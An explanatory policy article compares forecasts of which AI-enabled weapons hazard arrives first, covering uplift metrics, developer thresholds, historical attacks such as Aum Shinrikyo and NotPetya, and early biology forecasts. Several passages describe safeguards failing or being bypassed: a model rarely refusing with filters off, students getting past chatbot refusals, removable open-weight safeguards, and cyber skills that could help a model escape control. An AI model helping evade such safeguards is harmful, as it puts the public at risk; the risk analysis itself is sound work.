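# Which AI-enabled hazard arrives first? Forecasts for biology, cyber, chemistry and nuclear weapons

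## What it means for a hazard to arrive first

Large AI models answer technical questions, write software and, increasingly, carry out long computer tasks without help. Some of these skills would help someone who wants to do harm. Since 2023, the companies that build the models, several governments and some forecasters have tried to work out which kind of harm to prepare for first, but they have not agreed.

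The dispute covers four domains. Biological weapons use infectious agents or toxins to cause disease. Chemical weapons injure by poison. Nuclear weapons release the energy of fission or fusion. Cyber attacks break into computers and networks to steal, extort or disrupt. Policy documents often group the first three with radioactive materials under the abbreviation CBRN, as the research group Convergence Analysis did in its 2024 review of AI regulation.

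Much of the disagreement is about the word "first". Two people who agree on the facts may still name different domains, because one is thinking of a test result and the other of an attack that kills a million people.

### Uplift, thresholds and safeguards

Uplift is how much better a person does with an AI model than with the tools they would otherwise have. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) defines it as the performance of people who have the model divided by the performance of people who have only web search and other ordinary tools. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing. If people without the model can do nothing, the denominator is zero and the ratio is infinite, which Vaccaro and colleagues would treat as a warning sign in itself.

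A model's measured uplift depends on the baseline. OpenAI defines one of its danger levels by comparison with the tools available in 2021. The same model would show less uplift if it were compared with today's search engines, which may themselves return an AI-written answer.

Who gets the help also matters. Novice uplift helps people with little training in the field. The Carnegie Endowment explains in a primer on AI safety commitments that few people have the expertise to make a chemical or biological weapon, and fewer still of those want to, so a model that could stand in for an expert adviser would greatly increase the number of people both able and willing to make one. Expert uplift helps trained specialists or state programmes, which are far fewer but might attempt something worse. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) similarly distinguishes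 wider access to known threats from help with novel ones.

A threshold is a capability level that a developer defines in advance and ties to stronger safeguards. The Carnegie Endowment calls such a capability a "tripwire", meaning that a model with it must have certain protections in place before release. OpenAI has two levels, High and Critical. For biology and chemistry, High means the model can meaningfully help novices create known threats. Critical means it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can do the whole technical job without a human. Anthropic has two roughly similar levels. Google DeepMind has a single CBRN threshold, for attackers with low to medium resources. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares the wordings and finds that they converge at the lower level but diverge at the upper one.

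Safeguards are the refusals, filters, monitoring and access limits that stop users from using a dangerous capability. They come in layers, and one layer can fail while another holds. In autumn 2026 the biosecurity organisation SecureBio tested an early variant of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra with the outer filters switched off, and the model rarely refused the requests in one misuse benchmark. The versions with full production safeguards refused throughout. After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied a variant that refused all the requests, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026).

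None of this protects an open-weight model, one whose parameters anyone can download, because whoever holds the parameters can remove the safeguards.

### Five meanings of arrival

**A capability shown in a test** is the earliest event that people call arrival. In early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. If arrival is judged by a test of expert knowledge, there is a strong case for an early arrival in biology.

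Cyber leads if the measure is a test of a complete attack. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent five months building a simulated company network, known as a cyber range, and predicted that no model released in 2026 would defeat it. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that GPT-6.2 Astra defeated it in all 12 attempts. A setup error had given the model more internal access at the start than AISI intended. Anterola and colleagues looked for an equivalent in biology, meaning an evaluation that covers the whole chain from plan to attack, that several parties accept and that still leaves room for models to score higher, and found none.

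**A threshold declared** is a company's decision, and which hazard came first depends on the level of the threshold. Biology and chemistry came first at the lower level. In May 2025 Anthropic provisionally declared that Claude Opus 4 had crossed its lower chemical and biological threshold. OpenAI treated its ChatGPT agent as High in the same domains, though it said it had no definitive evidence that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. Cyber came first at the upper level. In September 2026 GPT-6 Astra became OpenAI's first model at the Critical level for cyber, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). Two months later GPT-6 Astra's successors were also Critical for cyber but only High for biology and chemistry, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026).

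These declarations are weak evidence about the relative danger of the domains. OpenAI defines its biological High level by the help a person gets, but its cyber levels by what the model can do. A company may also have no formal threshold for a domain. In April 2026, Anthropic's Mythos Preview completed a 32-step simulated network attack in 6 of 10 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 completed it in 2 of 10. Anterola and colleagues point out that only GPT-5.5, the weaker model, reached a formal cyber threshold, because Anthropic had none.

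**Uplift measured in people** requires an experiment with a control group. METR describes one, run by the research group Active Site, in which 153 novices did eight weeks of laboratory work, some with AI models and the others with only the internet. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports no statistically significant advantage on the most demanding measure, success across all three core tasks, but signs of modest help on single tasks. By contrast, in Anthropic's own trials of written plans, people with Claude Opus 4.5 had raw protocol scores 1.97 times as high as those of people without it, just under the ratio of 2 that Anthropic had set in advance as its signal. Anterola and colleagues warn that the samples were small and that Anthropic gave no confidence intervals.

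So the biological hazard has nearly arrived on written tasks, but not in laboratory work. Cyber is harder to place on this scale because when a model runs an attack by itself, there may be no person whose improvement could be measured.

Counting **recorded attacks or incidents** favours cyber almost by default, because there are so many attempts that some will involve AI early. The FBI received 859,532 complaints of internet crime in 2024, whereas Anterola and colleagues judge the modern base rate of sophisticated biological attacks to be effectively zero. The recorded case in biology fell short of an attack. In September 2026 Anthropic said that it had blocked scientists who used Claude "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

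Most people who ask which hazard arrives first fear a catastrophe. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) separates the hazard (a model with the capability), the event (someone releases an agent) and the consequence (mass injury and death). The tests and thresholds above concern the hazard. The hazard can be most advanced in one domain for years without ever leading to mass injury and death there, while the first successful attempt in a domain with few recorded incidents can cause them.

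### How severe the harm must be

Even among people who define arrival as actual harm, the order of the hazards changes with the amount of harm they require. Two laws on advanced AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act, set the threshold at death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or a billion dollars in damage. Chin's example of a catastrophic risk is several million deaths, and forecasting surveys use other definitions.

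If the threshold is 50 deaths, chemistry is more likely to arrive first. An attack of that size requires neither a pandemic pathogen nor a nuclear weapon, and a poison can harm people without spreading from one to another. But because it doesn't spread that way, the harm stays close to the release, which makes chemistry a poor candidate for a million deaths.

If a hazard arrives when it causes $100 billion in losses, cyber has the advantage as long as a year's attacks are added together. Anterola and colleagues start from an estimate that cybercrime causes about $500 billion in damage a year worldwide, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Cybercrime therefore probably passes the threshold without any AI, so it makes more sense to measure how much damage AI adds. They give an illustrative figure of $67.9 billion a year for that added damage, about 73% of it from ordinary crime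 such as phishing and business email fraud. Cyber's advantage is much smaller if the threshold applies to a single incident, because few intrusions cost anything close to $100 billion, while the Carnegie Endowment cites an estimate of $13.8 trillion in lost output from Covid-19.

If a hazard must kill a million people to count as having arrived, biology is more likely to come first. A pathogen that spreads on its own can multiply the effect of one release. The Carnegie Endowment cites between 7 and 13 million excess deaths from Covid-19. A nuclear weapon could also kill a million people, but an attacker would first need highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

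The rules themselves set very different bars for harm. Anthropic's upper biological threshold refers to damage "far beyond" that of Covid-19, so an attack could exceed the standard in the Californian law many times over and still do much less harm than this threshold describes.

### A chain with two factors

A simple model shows why the domains respond so differently to the same adviser. Suppose that an attack succeeds only if the attacker gets the know-how right and also manages the material and handling steps: obtaining what the attack needs, working with it and using it. If the two are independent, then

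*chance of success* = *know-how* × *material and handling*.

Perfect advice raises the know-how factor to 1 but doesn't change the material and handling factor, so the chance of success can't exceed that second factor. The numbers below are invented to show the arithmetic; nobody has measured the real values.

| Domain | Know-how | Material and handling | Success without AI | Success with perfect advice | Increase |
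|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear | 0.2 | 0.0001 | 0.00002 | 0.0001 | 5 times |
| Biology | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 100 times |
| Chemistry | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.1 | 5 times |
| Cyber | 0.02 | 0.9 | 0.018 | 0.9 | 50 times |

An attacker's chance of success starts highest in chemistry, rises by the largest factor in biology and ends highest in cyber. Someone who measures uplift as a ratio will therefore worry most about biology, while someone who asks where an attacker is most likely to succeed will worry most about cyber. The ratio alone can also mislead, because the chance rises fivefold for both nuclear and chemistry, yet a chemical attacker ends up a thousand times more likely to succeed than a nuclear one.

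Advice improves gradually, so suppose that a mediocre adviser multiplies know-how by the same amount in every domain, with know-how capped at 1. Chemistry stays ahead until the multiplier reaches about 5.6, when cyber overtakes it.

The result for biology depends heavily on how we classify tacit knowledge, the practical skill that people learn by doing and find hard to write down. The table counts it as know-how, so perfect advice supplies it. Suppose instead that biology's 0.01 is the product of 0.1 for what a text can teach and 0.1 for practical skill, and that advice improves only the first. Success then rises from 0.001 to only 0.01, a factor of 10, and cyber has the largest gain as well as the highest end point. Real advice is also imperfect. According to Homeland Security News Wire, an analysis by SecureBio and the research organisation RAND of transcripts from the Active Site trial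 found that the models frequently gave incorrect advice.

Treating the steps as independent is also a simplification. A group that can solve the know-how problem is probably also better than average in the laboratory. Anterola and colleagues, who use a longer chain of the same type for biology, would therefore estimate each step separately for each class of attacker. They also note that some steps have several routes. If either of two independent routes is enough, and each has a 0.1 chance of working, the step succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.19, so a chain that counts only one route understates the risk.

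The material factor can also change. Laboratory automation could raise it, and tighter control of precursor chemicals and synthetic DNA could lower it. Anterola and colleagues accept that physical steps limit biological attacks for now, but they regard this as a temporary assumption that someone has to keep checking.

The two-factor model leaves out four things, any of which can reverse the order it gives. It omits the number of attempts and the size of the harm. Anterola and colleagues include both: expected harm = attempts × chance of success × harm per success. With invented numbers again, a thousand cyber attacks a year, each with a 0.9 chance of success and $1 million in damage, come to $900 million a year. One biological attempt per century, with a 0.1 chance of success and $1 trillion in damage, comes to $1 billion a year. AI can also change the number of attempts and the harm per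 success. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) separates a higher chance of success from "volume uplift", which means more attacks, and "target uplift", which means larger and better defended victims.

The table also leaves out safeguards. It assumes that the attacker has access to all of the model's knowledge, which is nearly true for an open-weight model but much less so for one behind filters and identity checks. Anterola and colleagues account for safeguards with a multiplier, which is 1 for ordinary public access, lower for restricted access, and possibly higher than 1 for open weights.

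The last omission is defence, which probably matters most for cyber, where the same model that finds a flaw can help to repair it. Anterola and colleagues calculate that defensive AI that cancelled 75% of the added harm from ordinary cybercrime would cut their $67.9 billion estimate to about $30.7 billion. Mathur reports in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* that AISI similarly qualified its own result, noting that a real attacker would still have to get into the network and avoid or outpace the people watching it.

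## What limited attackers before AI, up to 2022

Forecasts about AI and weapons draw on a few earlier attacks. The most informative are the chemical attacks by a Japanese cult in the 1990s, the US anthrax letters of 2001 and the NotPetya malware of 2017. All of these happened before anyone could ask a capable language model for help, so they are evidence of what limited attackers who had to rely on books, colleagues and trial and error.

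### Aum Shinrikyo

The cult Aum Shinrikyo pursued chemical, biological and nuclear weapons within a few years, under one leader and with one pool of money, which makes it the nearest thing to a natural experiment for comparing the three. It killed people with chemical weapons, apparently harmed nobody with biological ones and never came close to building a nuclear one.

The main study of the cult's weapons work is *Aum Shinrikyo* (2011), which Danzig, Sageman, Leighton and several other researchers wrote for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington research institute. The team interviewed and wrote to former leaders of the cult, some of whom were on death row (CNAS, 2011). Bleek, who worked on the early stages of the study, writes in *Revisiting Aum Shinrikyo* that nobody seems to have questioned them in detail about biology before, because Japanese investigators cared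 more about the chemical programme, which had produced casualties.

Aum started as a yoga studio in Tokyo in the mid-1980s. Its founder, Shoko Asahara, predicted an apocalypse, and the cult's humiliating result in the 1990 parliamentary election seems to have persuaded him to hasten it. By 1995 the cult had about 10,000 members in Japan and many more in Russia. The Japanese government put its assets at over 100 billion yen, or about $1 billion, according to *Global Proliferation of Weapons of Mass Destruction* (1995), a staff inquiry by the US Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations. The cult's "ministry" of science and technology had more than 300 members, some of them skilled scientists.

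These totals overstate the weapons effort. About a dozen people in the inner circle carried out the attacks, while ordinary members helped staff the production sites, probably often without knowing what they were making. Bleek says the cult spent millions of dollars on its unconventional weapons, a small part of a billion. A commenter on the forum post *Smokey, This is not ’Nam* says the chemical plant alone cost $30 million, but this figure is unverified.

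The cult tried biological weapons first. In 1990 it released what it hoped was botulinum toxin, a bacterial poison, near sites including two US naval bases, Narita airport and the Japanese parliament. Nobody fell ill. It switched to anthrax bacteria in 1992, which also did no harm, then returned to the toxin in 1993 and failed again. Even members who accidentally exposed themselves stayed healthy. Asahara eventually decided that American warnings about bioterrorism were meant to trick groups like his into wasting their time.

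The chemical programme ran alongside the biological one and eventually replaced it. On 27 June 1994 cult members released the nerve agent sarin in the city of Matsumoto to try to kill judges in a case against the cult. Eight people died, the last of them in 2008. On 20 March 1995 members released sarin on the Tokyo subway. Police had planned to raid the cult that day, and members in the Japanese armed forces had warned it.

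The Tokyo casualty figures vary with the source and its date. Zanders's *Assessing the Risk of Chemical and Biological Weapons Proliferation to Terrorists* gives 13 dead and more than 5,500 injured. Other counts of the dead range from 12 to 14, and one source puts the injured at just under 3,800, of whom nearly 1,000 were hospitalized. Together the two attacks killed about 20 people.

Danzig and colleagues concluded that chemical weapons were more accessible to a group like Aum than biological ones. *Cult Demonstrates Chemical Terrorism Threat* (Global Security Newswire, 2011) reports that the cult could buy what it needed for sarin on the open market, and that Danzig thought someone with the right training could follow a recipe. Biological weapons required more tacit knowledge. "You need to have a hands-on feel for growing bacteria in a lab," Danzig said when the study came out.

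Bleek thinks the biological programme had several problems, many of which could each have caused it to fail on its own. The cult probably never had a harmful strain of either organism. It avoided legitimate suppliers, apparently because it feared that police could trace a purchase. Even if the cult had obtained a harmful strain, it would probably have struggled to grow it, and if it had succeeded, members would almost certainly have exposed themselves to it. The cult's crude release methods would then have made few outsiders sick, if any.

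If two key members are right, missing information explains only part of this. They said the anthrax team knew it had a harmless vaccine strain and planned to make it dangerous. Bleek thinks that was almost certainly beyond the team's abilities.

The cult's organisation also hindered its weapons work. Leaders exaggerated the progress of their projects to please Asahara. Police pursuit was lax, and when neighbours complained about a foul smell during one of the anthrax releases, police collected samples that nobody tested until after the subway attack. Police still disrupted the work. After officers arrested three leaders for land fraud in 1990, the cult expected a raid and dismantled its chemical and biological facilities.

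Aum's chemical and biological programs had the same money, leader and motive but different staff, so the domains themselves may not explain the whole gap between their results. Masami Tsuchiya, who led the sarin team, had a master's degree in organic chemistry. Seiichi Endo, who led the biological work, had trained in virology and had little practical experience with bacteria. A bacteriologist in his place might have narrowed the gap. Bleek blames bungling about as much as the inherent difficulty of the task. *Aum Shinrikyo's Biological Weapons Program* puts more weight on the difficulty, arguing that a group with such resources and motivation would have succeeded if the task were as easy as many people claimed. Aum's record supports the narrower conclusion that a group could have plenty of money and hundreds of educated recruits and still lack the practical skill it needed.

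Aum was much better at making a chemical weapon than at using one, so the Tokyo death toll is not an upper limit for chemical attacks. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* estimates that the attack could have killed hundreds of people, potentially thousands, if the cult had released the sarin as it originally planned.

Aum also wanted nuclear weapons, but it got no further than looking for a weapon or the materials to make one. Kiyohide Hayakawa, the cult's "construction minister", visited Russia 21 times between 1992 and 1995. Papers that police seized from him contained the question "how much is a nuclear warhead?" and several prices, but the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations could not tell whether they reflected real negotiations. Its staff confirmed that an employee of the Kurchatov Institute, a leading Russian nuclear laboratory, belonged to the cult.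 In Australia, Aum paid about $400,000 for a 500,000-acre sheep farm in an area with a known uranium deposit, took out eight mining leases and told a geologist that it wanted to export the ore. Even with ore, Aum would have been far from having a weapon, and despite its contacts in Russia it never obtained any highly enriched uranium or plutonium.

### The 2001 anthrax letters

Unlike Aum, which had money but no working biological weapon, the person behind the 2001 anthrax letters apparently had one without needing a fortune or an organisation. The letters went to US news organisations and members of Congress that autumn. Five people died and 17 fell ill. The Justice Department closed the case in February 2010, concluding that Bruce Ivins had planned and carried out the attacks alone.

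Ivins was a long-time anthrax researcher at the US Army's medical research institute for infectious diseases, according to a government statement in beSpacific's *AP*. If the finding is right, his job gave him the training, equipment and dangerous strain that Aum's team lacked. Investigators traced the anthrax to a single batch he had created and maintained, according to the Harvard National Security Journal (2010).

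No court tested this account because Ivins killed himself in 2008 before prosecutors could bring charges, as the FBI acknowledges. The National Academy of Sciences later reviewed the scientific methods behind the case, and the Justice Department's *Amerithrax Documents* include the government's February 2011 response. The sender's skills matter more here than the sender's identity. Chin, who treats the letters as the historical precedent for an AI-enabled biological attack, cites investigators' conclusion that the perpetrator had sophisticated laboratory equipment and knew how to produce highly purified anthrax.

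Lack of motive also seems to limit biological attacks. The United States alone produces nearly 10,000 doctorates in biology and biomedical science a year, Transformer notes, yet the 2001 letters remain the deadliest biological attack in modern American history. Most people with the skill evidently don't want to attack, and nobody has a good count of those who want to but lack the skill.

The five deaths are also weak evidence of the most harm a trained person could do. The toll reflects the sender's choice to mail letters to particular recipients as well as the sender's ability.

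### NotPetya

NotPetya was malware that spread in 2017 from the servers of a Ukrainian software firm to companies around the world and paralysed their operations. It looked like ransomware, which locks files until the victim pays, but some experts think its purpose was to destroy data. The shipping company Maersk, which had nearly one-fifth of the world's shipping capacity, lost 49,000 computers and spent more than $300 million on recovery, according to Security Magazine.

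Attacks like this are limited by knowledge of how to break in, and NotPetya's developers got much of that knowledge from others. Columbia SIPA (2022) describes how the malware combined a hacking tool stolen from the US National Security Agency (NSA) with one that a French researcher had created in 2011. The NSA had found a flaw in Windows and built a tool to exploit it, which was expensive. After the theft, other people could copy the tool at almost no cost. Nothing comparable happened in biology, where Aum's educated recruits could not make what they had read work in practice.

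This makes cyber look like the domain in which small groups could most easily gain the abilities of states, though NotPetya is not an example. Fortune (2018) reports that Britain and then the United States attributed it to Russia in February 2018, and that Russia denied responsibility. Comparing NotPetya with Aum therefore means comparing a government with a cult. States were presumably also behind Chin's main precedent for cyber, the Stuxnet worm, which reportedly disabled about 1,000 centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant.

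The White House estimated the total damage at $10 billion, much more than the losses companies disclosed. By the end of 2017, the security firm Cybereason had counted $1.2 billion in reported losses, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Year in Review*, and the count was still rising. A later list gives $870 million for the drug company Merck, $400 million for FedEx, $384 million for Saint-Gobain, $300 million for Maersk, $188 million for Mondelēz and $129 million for Reckitt Benckiser. These total about $2.3 billion, so more than three-quarters of the White House estimate must come from other victims or from costs that these companies did not count.

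NotPetya directly killed few people, if any. It may have come closest to harming public health at Merck, which had to stop production and borrow HPV vaccine from the US emergency stockpile. The White House called NotPetya the costliest cyberattack in history, but its $10 billion in damage was a tenth of the $100 billion that some definitions of catastrophe require.

### The order before AI

The table compares the domains by what attackers lacked and by the worst result achieved by anyone not acting for a state. The cyber row therefore leaves out NotPetya and uses ordinary crime instead, which is most naturally measured as a yearly total. Industry analysts expected ransomware to cost businesses $5 billion in 2017, a figure that may include some of NotPetya's damage.

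| Domain | What was scarce | Worst non-state result | Place by deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical | Trained chemists, money for a plant and skill in using the weapon; materials were easier to get | Aum's two sarin attacks: about 20 dead, thousands injured | 1 |
| Biological | Practical skill and a dangerous strain; money did not make up for them | The anthrax letters: 5 dead, 17 ill | 2 |
| Cyber | Knowledge of how to break in, until someone leaked or stole it; little material or money | Ransomware: billions of dollars a year, few direct deaths | 3 |
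| Nuclear | Fissile material | No weapon, despite interest from Aum and al-Qaeda | 4 |

Chemistry comes first if the measure is deaths, and cyber almost certainly does if it is money. The laws in California and New York count either kind of harm, and attacks in both domains had already passed their thresholds. *Transformer* reports that the Tokyo sarin attack killed 14 people and severely injured 50, which is above the threshold of 50 deaths or serious injuries. The NotPetya cyberattack passed the alternative threshold of a billion dollars in damage, although a state was behind it. In biology, the anthrax letters fell below the casualty threshold, killing or sickening 22 people.

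Of Aum's weapons efforts, the biological one is where better advice and coaching could have changed the result most. Aum's chemists succeeded without AI, and its nuclear buyers needed a material that no adviser could supply. The biological team had money, premises and persistence but lacked skill. Aum's history can't show whether a text-based adviser could have given them that skill.

The ranking by deaths is fragile because it depends on two perpetrators. Excluding Aum would put biology ahead of chemistry, and excluding the sender of the anthrax letters would leave biology with no deaths, the same as nuclear. Bleek knew of only two non-state efforts to make and spread anthrax or an airborne biological weapon, and one of them killed people. With one success in two attempts, an exact 95% confidence interval for the chance of success runs from about 1% to 99%. Aum's repeated releases add little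 to the sample, since they probably failed for the same reason each time.

A long period without attacks is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. No non-state group killed thousands of people with a biological weapon in the 28 years from 1995 to 2022. But even if the true rate had been one such attack every nine years, there would have been about a one in 20 chance of seeing none in that time. Danzig compared the risk from violent cults to Russian roulette, in which most chambers are empty and one is loaded. The comparison is a fair warning against taking comfort from Aum's failures, but it provides no estimate of how likely such a group is to succeed.

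Aum's biological attacks went unnoticed at the time and came to light because the group later killed people with sarin. Other failed programmes may never have been discovered, in which case the known cases overstate how often attackers succeed and understate how many have tried.

The reasons for the order are more reliable than the death counts. Nuclear weapons belong last because they require fissile material, which would be true however many groups had tried to build one. The US government's Nth Country Experiment in the 1960s had already suggested that design was the smaller obstacle. The case for putting chemistry ahead of biology is weaker because it relies on Danzig's account of recipes and hands-on skill, which draws largely on one cult that had a good chemist and a biologist with the wrong training for the work.

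## 2023, and the early case for putting biology first

Aum's biologists had money, premises and time but lacked skill, some of which advice can supply. After capable chatbots reached the public in late 2022 and early 2023, the main argument for putting biology first became that expertise was the biggest barrier to a biological weapon and that chatbots could supply it. A contagious agent also spreads by itself, so the size of an outbreak doesn't depend on how much of the agent an attacker can make.

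The argument doesn't apply well to nuclear, chemical and cyber threats. A chatbot can't supply fissile material, poisons don't spread from person to person, and the cyberattacks that chatbots could clearly help with had killed few people.

### The MIT classroom exercise

Early evidence came from an exercise in an MIT course called Safeguarding the Future, described in *Can large language models democratize access to dual-use biotechnology?* (Soice, Rocha and colleagues, 2023). Three groups of three or four people with no scientific background had one hour to find out whether chatbots could help them cause a pandemic. They could put up to 25 questions to GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, and could also use GPT-3.5, Bing, Bard and several open-source models.

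Within the hour, the chatbots had named four viruses that might cause a pandemic, explained how scientists obtain such viruses, pointed to published methods and suggested what someone without laboratory skills could do instead. Two groups got past occasional refusals with tricks anyone could find online, and the third met no refusals. Soice and colleagues concluded that language models "will make pandemic-class agents widely accessible as soon as they are credibly identified".

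That conclusion goes well beyond what the exercise could show. No group worked without chatbots, so there is no way to calculate uplift. The students could also use search engines on their own devices, so some of what they found may not have come from the chatbots. They had already heard experts discuss deliberate pandemics and so knew more about the subject than a typical novice. Nobody tried any laboratory work. Soice and colleagues acknowledge much of this, calling the study a qualitative classroom exercise without repeated prompts or detailed records.

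They also accept that chatbots could not yet guide a non-expert through reliably causing a pandemic, but they mostly blame the limits of public knowledge about which viruses could cause one. One of the four viruses was out of reach for non-scientists, and the chatbots overlooked one of the requirements for making it. The other three were poor candidates for a pandemic, because many people already had some immunity or because the virus might not spread well between humans. If that is right, when the hazard arrives depends on what virologists publish next as well as on how good the models become. A contagious agent also has some natural limits, because immunity and poor transmission restrict the harm even though the amount released does not.

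Soice and colleagues published anyway because the possible harm was so large. They put deaths from Covid-19 at 20 million or more, which is above the Carnegie Endowment's range, and they argue that this is more than a large nuclear device would kill in a major city. They also estimate that releasing one of the viruses would kill a million people in expectation, even if it had only a 5% chance of causing a pandemic and a tenth of its historical fatality rate. That implies about 20 million deaths if the pandemic happens. Harm on that scale is enough to put biology at the top of a list even if the probability of a pandemic is small, but a small probability is very hard to estimate from a one-hour exercise.

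### Sandbrink's argument

The biosecurity researcher Jonas Sandbrink made a more careful case the same month in *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023). He criticises the MIT exercise for having no control group and calls it an open question whether chatbots taught people more than search engines did. He bases his own argument on history and the kinds of knowledge earlier weapons programmes lacked.

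Sandbrink separates chatbots from biological design tools, which are models trained on biological data that help design proteins and other biological agents. Chatbots mainly help more people do what experts already can, while design tools mainly raise the limit on what experts can do and might eventually help a skilled group make a pathogen worse than any found in nature. Chatbots could also make the design tools easy for novices to use. Sandbrink thinks pathogens may be a greater risk than chemical weapons because they can spread from person to person.

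Sandbrink also divides tacit knowledge into kinds, and expects AI to help with some more than others. "Somatic" knowledge is physical, such as the muscle memory for using a pipette, and a chatbot may hardly help with it. "Weak" tacit knowledge consists of small adjustments to a procedure that nobody has written down but someone could put into words. "Communal" knowledge is spread across specialists in different fields. He thinks a good AI laboratory assistant could supply much of the weak and communal kinds, and that laboratory robots might later reduce the need for the somatic kind. In the two-factor model of an attack, that would put biology's gain from perfect advice between tenfold and a hundredfold.

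Sandbrink uses Aum as his example. Endo had access to relevant protocols and still failed to make the cult's vaccine strain of anthrax dangerous. Sandbrink thinks Endo might have succeeded with an AI assistant that gave tailored instructions and helped him work out what had gone wrong. Bleek's lower opinion of the team doesn't contradict this, since he was judging it without such help. But nobody can test Sandbrink's claim, and Aum had several other problems that would have remained.

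AI could also raise the risk without giving better advice. If people believe that an assistant makes laboratory work manageable, more of them may try it, and each attempt adds to the chance that someone succeeds. Sandbrink called the risks he described "still largely speculative" and did not say when they would arrive.

### Amodei's forecast and its date

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, did give a timeframe in his testimony to a subcommittee of the US Senate Judiciary Committee on 25 July 2023. In his prepared statement, *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he extrapolated from the systems of the time to those expected in two to three years. He saw a "substantial risk" that, without suitable guardrails, AI would become able to "fill in all the missing pieces" of producing a biological weapon. Many more people could then have the skills for a large-scale biological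 attack.

Two to three years from the hearing is July 2025 to July 2026. The forecast was about what people would be able to do, so it could come true without an attack.

The evidence was a six-month study that Anthropic ran with biosecurity experts. Some steps towards a weapon require knowledge that people can't find on Google or in textbooks, and they tested whether AI could supply it. Amodei reported that models at the time could fill in some of those steps, "but incompletely and unreliably". He described the results only in general terms and offered senators a private briefing. This was a reasonable precaution, but it meant the public couldn't check the finding.

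Amodei based his extrapolation on growth in computing. He said that the number of chips used to train a model was growing two- to fivefold a year, that chip speed was doubling every one to two years and that algorithms were becoming about twice as efficient each year. Multiplied together, these rates give about 6- to 20-fold growth a year, or 32- to 8,000-fold growth over two to three years. They measure what goes into a model and don't show how much a given increase would improve its help with laboratory problems.

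At the hearing, Amodei read a shorter opening statement that left out the forecast's condition about guardrails, according to the *Transcript* published by Hendrix (2023). Senator Richard Blumenthal, who chaired the hearing, had already said that several witnesses expected some of the most severe biological dangers within two years, and that they might arrive sooner. But Amodei also said that AI was not yet capable of helping to build a biological weapon, The Star reported in *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023).

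By July 2026 the forecast looked right about knowledge. OpenAI's o3 had beaten most virologists on troubleshooting questions within the two years, and both Anthropic and OpenAI had applied their lower biological thresholds to new models as a precaution. But "all the missing pieces" includes practical laboratory work, where the evidence was much weaker, as the novices' results in the Active Site trial suggest.

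The public record from those years also contains no large-scale biological attack carried out with AI help. We can infer little from this about whether Amodei was right, because the condition in his written forecast was only partly met. Companies put safeguards on the models that worried them most, although users can remove the safeguards from open-weight models.

The wording "substantial risk" makes the forecast hard to score. Suppose Amodei meant a 30% chance and a sceptic would have said 5%. If the event doesn't happen, the sceptic had given that outcome a 95% chance and Amodei 70%, so the result favours the sceptic by only about 1.4 to 1. One miss at those odds is a weak reason to stop listening to a forecaster, though it would be a much stronger one if Amodei had said 90%.

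### The first official rankings

Anthropic wrote its concern about biology into its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 19 September 2023. In it, Anthropic (2023) promised to add safeguards as its models reached defined levels of capability, and to pause development if the safeguards were not ready. Its "first area of effort" on misuse was to evaluate the risk of biological weapons. Work with experts on cyber, chemical, radiological and nuclear risks was to follow "in the near future".

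This order partly reflects which hazards Anthropic had already studied. Anthropic said that its tests, which also covered a model's ability to copy itself, focused on the sources of catastrophe that seemed most likely to arise first and for which it expected to be able to design reasonable assessments. It had already spent six months studying biology with outside experts, so it was better prepared to write tests for biology than for anything else. By contrast, Amodei had told the Senate only that the company "suspect[ed]" similar misuse might be possible in the cyber, chemical and nuclear domains.

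The policy did include some cyber skills. Three of Anthropic's five sample tasks for judging whether a model could act and spread without human help involved breaking into computers or stealing access credentials. Anthropic tested these skills because they might help a model escape control, and left for later the question of how much they would help a human criminal.

President Biden signed *Executive Order 14110* on 30 October 2023. Its opening passage lists fraud, discrimination, disinformation, lost jobs and risks to national security among the dangers of irresponsible AI use, but the Order treated biology specially in at least two places. Sandbrink, in a later version of his article, notes that it required federally funded researchers to use DNA from suppliers that screen orders. The Order also required developers to report models trained with more than a certain amount of computation.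 Longterm Wiki gives the threshold as 10^26 operations for general models and 10^23 for biological ones, a thousand times lower.

A model trained on biological data is closer to one of Sandbrink's design tools than to a chatbot. Such tools generally need much less computation, so a threshold set for large chatbots would have missed them. The lower threshold therefore doesn't mean that the administration judged biology a thousand times more urgent, but it does show that it worried about AI helping experts as well as chatbots helping novices. President Trump rescinded the Order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

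The British government ranked the risks differently that same October. Its *Safety and security risks of generative artificial intelligence to 2025 (Annex B)* rated digital risks both the most likely to occur and the highest in impact up to 2025. The digital category included fraud, scams, impersonation and images of child sexual abuse as well as cyber attacks. Officials thought that AI could help violent groups gather knowledge about chemical, biological and radiological weapons, but that attackers would still need components, equipment and tacit knowledge. They judged that dependence on physical supply chains would "almost certainly" (a probability of 95% or more on their scale) remain an obstacle to sophisticated physical attacks.

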